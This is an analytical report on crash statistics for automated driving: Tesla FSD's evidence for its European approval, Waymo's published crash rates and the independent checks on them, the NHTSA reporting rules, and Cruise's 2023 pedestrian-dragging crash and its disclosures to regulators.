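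| Minor collisions in lane changes, North America | 377 million lane changes | 500 million manual lane changes | 0.01 on highways, 0.05 elsewhere |
| Driver fatigue on highways, North America | 1.6 million miles | Manual, 2.1 million miles | 0.33 |
| Test fleet, Europe | 793,000 miles | None | No collisions "due to FSD" |
| Fixed routes in six European cities | 233,000 scenario tests | None | 99% passed |
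| Driving above the speed limit, Europe | 708 samples | Surrounding traffic | At or below the median speed in 98% of cases |

For Europe, the second row is more informative than the first. Manually driven Teslas have about 1.8 times as many major collisions per mile in North America as in Europe, so FSD has a harder standard to meet in Europe. Compared with European drivers, American FSD had 43% fewer major collisions on arterials and 16% fewer on urban collectors. It had no advantage on highways, and the 4% difference on local roads could easily be chance. Weighting FSD's rate on each road type by the miles Europeans drive there gives 0.245 major collisions per million miles, 14% fewer than the European drivers' 0.285. Compared with American drivers on matched roads, FSD has about half as many.

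This comparison puts FSD at a disadvantage because the software was driving on American roads, which are more dangerous. It also mixes countries, drivers and software versions, so it cannot show how FSD would perform in Europe. Tesla nevertheless says in one summary that FSD in America outperforms manual driving in Europe on every type of road, although the two highway rates in its own table are practically equal.

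The emergency-braking study measures FSD on European roads, but Tesla compared its own trained test drivers using FSD with ordinary customers. A better comparison would be with the same kind of test driver with FSD off. Tesla has almost 2 million miles of such driving in Europe, but the dashboard includes no braking rates for it. On local roads, where FSD showed no advantage, the estimate is based on only 37 braking events in 54,000 miles.

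In the fixed-route tests, cars repeatedly drove set routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Each traffic light, crossing or roundabout counted as a test, and the car failed if the safety driver had to take over to keep it safe or legal. Tesla reports a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. There were 2,267 failures, including 846 at traffic lights and 191 at stop signs. Multiplying each route's length by the number of runs gives about 22,900 km, or roughly one failed test every 10 km. The routes were deliberately difficult, and a single takeover may have failed several tests at once, but Tesla left out takeovers that happened between tests. The results still show how much the clean safety record depended on a driver who was ready to step in.

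The speed study supports the request to exceed speed limits, but it includes only moments when another vehicle was travelling nearby in the same direction, so it can't show how fast FSD drives on an empty road. Keeping pace with speeding traffic is also not evidence of safety.

### Zero collisions in 793,000 miles

The test-fleet result is the dashboard's most direct evidence about crashes with FSD in Europe. Tesla reports "zero major or minor collisions observed due to FSD performance" in more than 793,000 miles across eight countries. By the rule for a record with no events, the 95% upper limit is

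3 / 793,000 ≈ 3.8 collisions per million miles

or about one every 265,000 miles. Manually driven Teslas in Europe had 9,171 major and minor collisions in 7.83 billion miles, which is 1.17 per million. The test record is therefore compatible with a rate three times as high as that of ordinary Tesla drivers, and also with a much lower one.

At the ordinary rate, 793,000 miles would produce 0.93 collisions on average. The chance of having none is e^(−0.93), or 39%, so a typical group of European Tesla owners would have had a good chance of matching the record without FSD. With Tesla's larger total of 994,000 miles for all of Europe, the chance is still 31%.

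The count of zero collisions with FSD is harder to interpret because Tesla's test drivers were at the wheel. Tesla trains them to use FSD with as little human input as possible, but they can still step in to prevent a crash, which keeps the count at zero. They may also be more careful than customers. They drove another 1.95 million miles in Europe by hand without a collision, whereas customers would have had about 2.3 over that distance.

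The phrase "due to FSD" narrows the count further. It would exclude a crash in which another car hit the Tesla, and Tesla presumably decides what caused each crash. Tesla's American statistics include collisions regardless of blame. A table lower on the dashboard lists zero "collisions observed" with no mention of cause, so there may have been no collisions of any kind. Tesla does not explain the difference in wording.

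### Data since the approval and who can check them

Customers have since driven much farther than the test fleet. In June the RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had covered about 24 million km (15 million miles) in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It did not define a relevant incident or say whether FSD was on for the whole distance.

The definition matters because, at the European rate for manually driven Teslas, 15 million miles would produce about 17 collisions, four of them major. If the RDW meant that there were no collisions of any kind with FSD on, this would be strong evidence for the software, but it would also mean that nobody had bumped into any of these cars hard enough to register, which seems unlikely. If the RDW meant only that the software had not caused a serious crash, zero would be far less surprising.

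European rules require Tesla to report on the system's performance once a year, and the RDW has for now increased this to once a month. The regulator can analyse the reports, investigate further and impose measures on Tesla. Authorities in other countries receive some of the RDW's test information, but independent researchers do not and so cannot calculate a crash rate for FSD in the Netherlands.

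The evidence behind the approval is also only partly public. Tesla has published the dashboard. The RDW has published its conclusion, the amount of testing and an outline of its method, but not its test results or how it judged them. In August 2026 Reuters reported that Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024. In April 2025 a Tesla representative asked the RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, and said that Tesla could not provide more information until the matter was settled. The RDW answered that manufacturers could always ask for an exemption from disclosure. It told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and does not withhold information at Tesla's request.

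Regulators in six countries, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, also cited trade secrets when they refused to release FSD test data. Some secrecy is reasonable, since test files can reveal how a product works. A crash rate or a test score seems less likely to do so, and the RDW did not explain to Reuters how it would. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped draft European rules on automated driving, saw no reason to keep the testing details private.

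The RDW's own tests are independent in the sense that Tesla did not run them, but they can't replace Tesla's statistics for the public because only the authorities can read the results. The most detailed numbers available to journalists, drivers and politicians are still Tesla's.

### Reactions in other countries

Tesla owners in Norway cited the company's safety report when they wrote to the road authority, and one claimed that FSD could cut accidents by up to 90%. An official replied that the figures were "self-produced" and hard to relate to official accident statistics, according to Reuters. A Swedish investigator said his agency would "look beyond headline figures".

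Greece is the country where Tesla's figures are most likely to have influenced regulators. In May 2026, a Greek regulator said the country aimed to approve FSD and cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" showing a very significant drop in accidents. The transport ministry would not say whether the data came from Tesla.

Belgium accepted the Dutch approval in June. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), began its own assessment, paying particular attention to Finnish conditions. It later told Reuters that FSD often made safer decisions than a human driver, but questioned whether drivers could safely retake control after a sudden mistake. France's transport minister said in July that the country would not approve FSD in its current form, because of speeding and weak checks on driver attention.

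Tesla's fifth exemption request concerned speeding, and Tesla's evidence did not settle the matter. In November the RDW approved a change that lets the system exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The RDW also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla changed the name because regulators had concerns about the old one, according to Faisal (2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*).

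The EU has not yet decided. The committee discussed the subject for 25 minutes on October 6 without voting, as *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) had reported it would. Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supporting states to 12, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). Three more would satisfy the first voting condition, but the 65% population requirement would still apply, and a state that has accepted the system at home does not have to vote for it in the committee.

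ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says the vote may take place on December 15, 2026. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the Commission has confirmed Tesla must make further safety-related changes before it can get EU-wide approval. Musk still hopes for approval in December, according to Matta's *Tesla FSD*.

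## Waymo's published crash data and the federal crash reports

Waymo, like Tesla, produces its own safety statistics, but it also publishes its mileage, a list of the crashes it counted and the human crash data it used for comparison, so other people can redo most of the calculation. Researchers funded by insurers made their own comparison and found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, close to Waymo's 82%. A company's own evidence can therefore be good if outsiders can check the parts that matter. Waymo's data are weakest on deaths and on dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. Outsiders have not had a complete mileage figure for Tesla's robotaxis or, in many cases, a description of the crash. The early federal reports are consistent with a crash rate below the human one or several times above it.

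### Ride counts and crash counts

Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, mainly reports rides to investors. With its first-quarter results in April 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that Waymo had passed 500,000 fully autonomous rides a week, according to 9to5Google (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch noted that Alphabet gave no weekly figure on its July or October earnings calls. In mid-November a Waymo spokesperson was still saying "over half a million trips each week", although weekly driverless mileage had grown by about half since the second quarter, to 6 million miles. Rides may have grown more slowly than miles, or Alphabet may have stopped announcing them, which it can do at any time because the figure is voluntary.

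The other business figures are no more informative about safety. Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that the fleet passed 300 million autonomous miles in October. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

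Waymo publishes its crash data on a separate Safety Impact page. The latest edition covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The first three columns of numbers below come from Waymo. The last two are calculated from those three, assuming the human rate is exact.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes | 95% range for the reduction |
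|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 183 | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80 | 77% to 85% |

Waymo also uses these results to raise money. *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), Waymo's February announcement of a $16 billion investment round, reports a 90% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles alongside 400,000 weekly rides. An investor-facing figure can also be safety evidence, and the quality of that evidence depends on the method used to produce the figure.

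### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo counts only miles driven with nobody behind the wheel. This avoids the biggest problem with Tesla's statistics for its supervised system, which is that an attentive driver may have prevented some crashes. Remote staff can give a Waymo car information in unusual situations, but the car does the driving.

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and it includes crashes regardless of fault. A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone involved is hurt, including a pedestrian or someone in another car. For serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report and checks whether the officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death.

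Waymo bases its human baseline on police-reported crashes and estimated traffic in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars and trucks. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because human drivers crash more often in dense city centres than in suburbs.

NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the reported human injury-crash rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

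A human baseline can also mislead if it counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles, because police data show about 1.8 vehicles per crash. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second number is the right comparison. With the same correction, Google's early test fleet had a reportable crash rate slightly below the human rate rather than 1.6 times as high.

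### The peer-reviewed study and the insurance claims

The main published study is by Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo. Published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, it covers 56.7 million driverless miles and divides crashes into 11 types. Waymo's summary reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. An earlier paper by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported ones, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated-vehicle crash types.

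The larger study also found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reported. That implies about two Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had about 13. With so few crashes, the true reduction could have been from roughly 45% to 98%.

Researchers from Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, counted third-party liability claims instead of crashes. In these claims, someone else demands payment for damage or injury. Waymo can't keep a claim out of the data by describing a crash favourably, because the other party files it. Unlike the crash counts, liability claims also depend partly on who was to blame.

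Their first study covered only 3.8 million miles. The second covered 25.3 million and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring such cars. The study counted nine property-damage claims where 78 were expected, and two injury claims where 26 were expected. By the same arithmetic as before, the reductions could be 78% to 95% for property damage and 72% to 99% for injuries.

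The second study also compared Waymo with recent car models, which are safer than average. The reductions were nearly the same, at 86% and 90%. The age of the comparison cars therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage, though it was a serious weakness in Tesla's national comparison.

### Does the 90% claim hold up?

Waymo's claim of 90% fewer serious-injury crashes was already somewhat out of date when it appeared in the funding announcement. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) dates the underlying data to September 2025. Later editions give larger reductions, including 92% in a Waymo update covering 2025 and 94% in Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

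| Data through | Driverless miles | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Waymo crashes this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% | 2 |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 90% | 3 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% | 3 |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% | 3 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% | 3 |

The last column is an estimate that applies the latest human rate to every row. It suggests the percentage has risen since September 2025 because mileage doubled while the number of serious crashes stayed at about three.

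The software may have improved, but chance could also explain the pattern. If three crashes fell at random over 271 million miles, all three would fall within the first 127 million about 10% of the time. Missing police reports could also explain it, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. If two such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall back to 91%. The claim of a reduction of about 90% therefore holds up well, but the difference between 90% and 95% means very little.

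### An outside check

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to find out how often Waymo's cars have the kind of crash a person would report to the police.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies with cars that can drive themselves. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded cases on private property, cases with a human driving, and events that were not crashes, such as being hit by a parking gate. That left 736 incidents, and two of the three authors had to agree on how to classify each one. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22% of them.

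Of those crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval, 60% to 75%). A Waymo car was the striking vehicle in 11 of the 64 crashes, and the authors considered the Waymo car a likely or possible main cause in ten.

The study is only partly independent. IIHS chose the method and controlled publication, but Waymo wrote the crash descriptions and supplied the mileage. Two of the authors had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. Still, only a very large error would overturn the result. At the human crash rate, 64 crashes correspond to about 16 million miles, so Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold. California also collects mileage from Waymo, which would make such an overstatement harder to hide.

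The IIHS study agrees with Waymo's overall figure for injury crashes but not with its city figures. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, while the IIHS rates imply about 76% and 81%, making the reduction larger in Phoenix. Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, who had 1.27 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's baseline for San Francisco is 6.71 because it adjusts for unreported crashes and concentrates on the streets its cars use. This baseline better matches Waymo's driving but requires more assumptions. Both comparisons put Waymo's injury crash rate well below that of human drivers, but the exact figure for any one city deserves little weight.

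### Deaths and other gaps in the averages

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The IIHS data support this. Human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 50 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a typical human driver would have had a one in three chance of doing the same.

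Waymo cites its reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, instead of a death rate. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful supporting evidence, but a simulation can only test the situations its designers put into it.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars change the roads as they are now. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether a Waymo is safer than a sober professional driver. Waymo says there are no public data for comparing crashes at different levels of severity with those of taxi or ride-hail drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used California records for a rougher comparison of Waymo and its then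 rival Cruise with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, but the data included only about a million driverless Waymo miles.

Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look better. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, and most of those crashes injured no one. But empty cars can't explain the whole reduction in injury crashes, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

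Critics quoted by Quartz (2026) also noted that Waymo operates only on city roads it has already mapped. The results may not apply to new places or to freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides in four cities, according to *Alphabet’s First-Quarter $5.7 B AI Revenues Strain Budgets*. It also halted service in Atlanta after a car stalled on a flooded road.

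Waymo's record with school buses is the clearest example of a danger missing from the crash data. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. In autumn 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had changed the software to fix the problem. NHTSA had already opened an investigation after a similar incident in Atlanta, and Waymo announced a software recall that December.

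Waymo said nobody had been hurt and pointed to its low rate of pedestrian injuries. Both points are relevant, but the crash data couldn't have revealed that its cars were passing stopped school buses, because Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched one of its cars. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, though a fault in shared software may recur in every car in the fleet that meets the same situation. A low crash rate is good evidence about the harm so far, but regulators still need to look for dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone.

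### What companies must report to NHTSA

Waymo's statistics and the IIHS study rely on NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of impact. For driverless cars, the first versions of the order covered almost any physical contact, however slight. NHTSA designed the order to find defects rather than to measure crash rates, so the IIHS researchers had to spend much effort cleaning the data.

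On June 16, 2025, NHTSA changed its reporting rules, introducing damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. This should remove many trivial incidents, but it makes raw counts from before and after the change hard to compare, since a company could report fewer crashes without driving any more safely. NHTSA also removed the postcode from the form that June and restored it in September, so Waymo's public crash list has a gap for the summer.

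The order still didn't require companies to report mileage when IIHS published its study in July 2026. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other companies do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a method that doesn't need mileage, comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports. This can show whether a company's cars have an unusual share of intersection crashes, for example, but not how often they crash.

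Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, including the software version, whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the accounts had something blacked out and some were entirely blank. They could still classify all but two of the incidents that met their other criteria. They recommended that NHTSA ban completely blank accounts.

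### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, a few days after the rules changed. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes there and withheld the written account of every one. For almost all of that time, each car carried a Tesla employee who could stop it. The senators' letter of June 2026 indicates that Tesla was still withholding crash details.

Nobody outside Tesla knew how far the cars had driven. In February 2026 Electrek estimated about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles, by extrapolating from a chart of paid miles in Tesla's earnings materials. But Tesla must report crashes whether or not a passenger is paying. If Tesla's cars drove about half their miles empty, as Waymo's do in California, they had covered about 1.6 million miles, and their crash rate was about half of Electrek's estimate.

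The severity of the crashes is just as uncertain. The table shows crashes per million miles under each mileage assumption, first counting all 14 crashes and then only 22% of them, the share of crashes in IIHS's older data that it considered worth reporting to the police.

| Assumed mileage | All 14 crashes | If 22% were worth reporting to police |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 17.5 | 3.9 |
| 1.6 million | 8.8 | 1.9 |

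Human drivers in Austin had 3.5 police-reported crashes per million miles in the IIHS study. Tesla's rate could therefore have been anywhere from just over half that to five times that. The lowest figure is probably too favourable, because Tesla's count already excluded some minor crashes under the new rules. But only the withheld accounts could show how many of the 14 crashes were serious.

Waymo is a fairer comparison for Tesla's full crash count because its reports also include minor crashes. In the IIHS sample, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. If Tesla's cars drove 800,000 miles, their rate is more than twice as high, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If they drove 1.6 million miles, the 95% range for their rate is about 5 to 15 crashes per million miles, so the two companies could have been equally safe. But Waymo's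 reports came from years with a stricter reporting rule, so equal reported rates would still suggest that Tesla's cars crashed more often.

Tesla later announced 1 million "unsupervised" miles and then 10 million "autonomous" miles, but these announcements have not made its mileage clearer. Dividing the same crash count by the second figure instead of the first would give a crash rate one-tenth as high. Teoh and colleagues recommended that NHTSA require every company to report its mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

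## Cruise and the October 2023 crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, also claimed that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. The claim was probably right for ordinary collisions. But on October 2, 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian just after another car had hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on with her underneath. None of Cruise's published averages measured what its cars did after a collision. Cruise failed to tell regulators plainly that the car had dragged her, and GM gave up on robotaxis 14 months after the crash.

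### What GM and Cruise promised

In October 2021, GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion in annual revenue by 2030, and it later set a revenue target of $1 billion for 2025. In its annual report for 2022, GM wrote that Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible", with safety as "the gating metric" for expansion.

Cruise reached a million miles with nobody at the wheel in February 2023, according to its *One Million Driverless Miles* (2023). In a later post on the safety of those miles, Cruise (2023) said it expected the total to double by the middle of the year. The post claimed that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting, 92% fewer collisions in which the Cruise car was the main contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

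In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved a larger driverless service in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, then asked Cruise to scale back (Koopman, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, 2024).

### The study of ride-hail drivers

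Cruise worked with GM and institutes at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech to measure how often human ride-hail drivers crash in San Francisco, because the national average understates crash rates in dense cities.

Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* uses 5.6 million miles of human ridehail driving recorded between 2016 and 2018, excluding some of the faster roads. A University of Michigan team monitored the larger fleet, which belonged to a GM subsidiary. A Virginia Tech team monitored a smaller fleet with more precise instruments, and both teams monitored some of the same cars. Each team's equipment missed some crashes, so Cruise built a statistical model that used the shared cars to estimate the true rate, 64.9 crashes per million miles.

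This is a much closer match than the national average Tesla uses. But Michigan's paper covered only the overall crash rate, and Cruise worked out the other two baselines itself. For risk of injury, it counted the 66 crashes in the data that were more severe, or 11.8 per million miles. For crashes in which the driver was the main contributor, it assumed that human drivers were mostly responsible for half of their crashes, then judged its own cars' responsibility case by case.

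The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2023) announced the study on September 27, 2023, five days before the crash. Cruise now claimed reductions of 65%, 94% and 74%, according to the PR Newswire release *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. The last two columns below are calculated from Cruise's figures, assuming the claims still covered the first million miles and the human rates are exact.

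| Claim | Human rate per million miles | Cruise collisions this implies | 95% range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% fewer collisions | 64.9 | 23 | 47% to 78% |
| 94% fewer as main contributor | 32.5 | 2 | 78% to 99% |
| 74% fewer with meaningful risk of injury | 11.8 | 3 | 25% to 95% |

The earlier claim of 54% also implies 23 collisions, because Cruise then used a rougher estimate of the human rate, about 50 per million miles. The improvement to 65% therefore seems to have come from a higher estimate for human drivers rather than better driving by Cruise's cars.

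Cruise listed 36 collisions in its first million miles, so it must have left about 13 out of its comparison with human drivers. It said it had matched the sensitivity of the equipment in the human-driven cars because its own sensors could detect the tap of a hand. This adjustment is fair in principle, but Cruise decided which collisions were too slight to count.

### The crash

The best technical account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Koopman used Exponent's findings to build a more detailed timeline. At about 9:29 p.m. a woman crossed a street in central San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

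| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.8 | She lands about 21.5 feet in front of the Cruise car | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
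| 1.8 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then sets off again | 0 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet | 0, after a peak of 7.7 mph |

The Nissan driver fled. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. Koopman disputes the conclusion about the Cruise car, citing a calculation in Exponent's report that immediate braking would have prevented the impact.

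A rough check supports Koopman. A car travelling at 18.4 mph and braking at 0.8 g, close to the limit on a dry road, stops in about 14 feet. That left about seven feet, or just over a quarter of a second, to react. The Cruise software took about half a second. Few people could react in a quarter of a second, but developers claim fast reactions as one of the main advantages of driverless cars.

There is less dispute about the dragging. The woman was so close to the car that its laser sensors detected only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over after a side impact. It was already in the outermost lane, but did not register this because of an error in its map.

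The car stopped early only because the pedestrian's body was interfering with a wheel. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

### Could the averages have revealed the fault?

Cruise's collision statistics may have been accurate. The later investigations concerned what Cruise had disclosed about this crash, and none of their published findings shows that its earlier counts were false. A journalist's review of company crash reports, which Newsio (2023) republished, found 102 crashes in roughly 6 million driverless miles by Waymo and Cruise together, most at low speed and apparently the other driver's fault. The review is only a partial check because it pools the two companies and relies on their own reports. Cruise's claim of fewer collisions overall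 is plausible, but its injury claim is based on about three collisions and deserves much less confidence.

Even accurate statistics could not have revealed this fault. Five of Cruise's 36 collisions involved pedestrians, cyclists or other people outside vehicles, and in all five the Cruise car was standing still. The data therefore included no case of a moving Cruise car hitting a person, and no information about what the car would do afterward.

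Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before October 2, but even that record was only limited evidence of safety. By the rule of three, which applies when no events have been recorded, the 95% upper limit on its injury rate was 3 / 5 million, or 0.6 pedestrian injuries per million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter, as Waymo's now does, would injure 30 pedestrians a quarter.

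Even with the crash included, Cruise's average is one serious injury in five million miles, or 0.2 per million, about the same as the 0.21 that Waymo uses for human drivers in its own cities. Because this average rests on a single event, the true rate could be far higher or lower. But the crash also revealed a fault in software that the whole fleet shared, which matters more than its effect on the average.

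On October 3, Cruise engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars, given their overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". A month later, Cruise recalled all 950 vehicles.

Tests aimed at this kind of situation would have been more likely to find the fault. Engineers could have put a dummy under a car on a test track, or simulated a person lying too close for the sensors to see. In his follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman also argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging without predicting the exact crash, simply by making the car wait for a remote operator's confirmation before it moved.

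### Who learned of the dragging, and when

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Cruise filed the resulting report with the CPUC in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

According to the report, an engineer posted in a company chat at 3:45 a.m. on October 3 that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before that day's meetings with officials. In notes from a preparatory meeting, the deputy general counsel called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly". But the team planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself", and wait for questions.

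| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on October 3 | When they learned more |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A clip that ended at the impact, and a statement that the car had come to "a complete stop" | Forbes reported the dragging on October 6, and Cruise described it publicly on October 24 |
| NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out, with no mention of the dragging | Full video that afternoon, written description on November 3 |
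| DMV | A video whose content is disputed, with no mention of the dragging | From another agency, then the full video on October 13 |
| CPUC | A phone call with no mention of the dragging | Full video on October 19 |
| City police, fire and transport officials | The full video, several times | The same day |
| Investors | No known briefing | From press reports, then Cruise's statement of October 24 |

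The press received the most misleading account. Cruise's leaders discussed the dragging at a 6:45 a.m. meeting and decided not to correct their public statement. Staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

The engineer showing NHTSA the video had a poor internet connection and at one point paused it at the impact without restarting it. Cruise sent the full video that afternoon, but omitted the dragging from the written crash report it filed about an hour later, although NHTSA's form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A second report, filed on October 11 according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, also omitted the dragging.

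DMV officials say the video they saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting say they showed the full video, though one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the engineer's computer could not determine which version was shown. Quinn Emanuel considered the dispute irrelevant because Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging in words.

The firm found many leadership failures but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise had given NHTSA the full video and played it for city officials on the same day. But colleagues recalled employees saying after the DMV meeting that they were lucky nobody had asked about the dragging.

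The report also has important gaps. Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm's clients included GM and that GM's internal discussions are missing from the report. The report therefore reveals little about what GM knew when it spoke to investors. GM knew about the dragging by early November, when it urged Cruise to include it in the next report to NHTSA.

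### What came out because regulators could demand it

The dragging would probably have become public anyway. Forbes heard about it from a San Francisco politician, and a Cruise contractor had photographed a trail of blood at the scene. But when the Forbes reporter asked to see the video, Cruise did not reply. Regulators could insist on seeing it. The CPUC sent a formal request on October 5, and on October 10 the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras.

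The DMV then made public, in its suspension order, its finding that the car had come to a complete stop before moving again at about 7 mph. The stop mattered because it meant the software had made a separate decision to drive on.

The explanation for that decision also became public largely through regulators. The DMV made an analysis of the cause a condition for restoring Cruise's permit. A CPUC judge ordered Cruise to attach the law firm's report to its settlement papers, and the appendix contained Exponent's findings, parts of which are still blacked out. Without these demands, a researcher working from Cruise's first two federal crash reports would have read about an ordinary collision started by another driver.

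### The penalties and GM's exit

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe around pedestrians after a collision and that Cruise had withheld information. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere that week and filed the recall on November 2. Vogt resigned, and in December the company cut 24% of its staff. In January 2024 it confirmed that the Justice Department and the SEC were investigating, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Under DOJ Investigation Following Published Report on Self-Driving Taxi Accident*.

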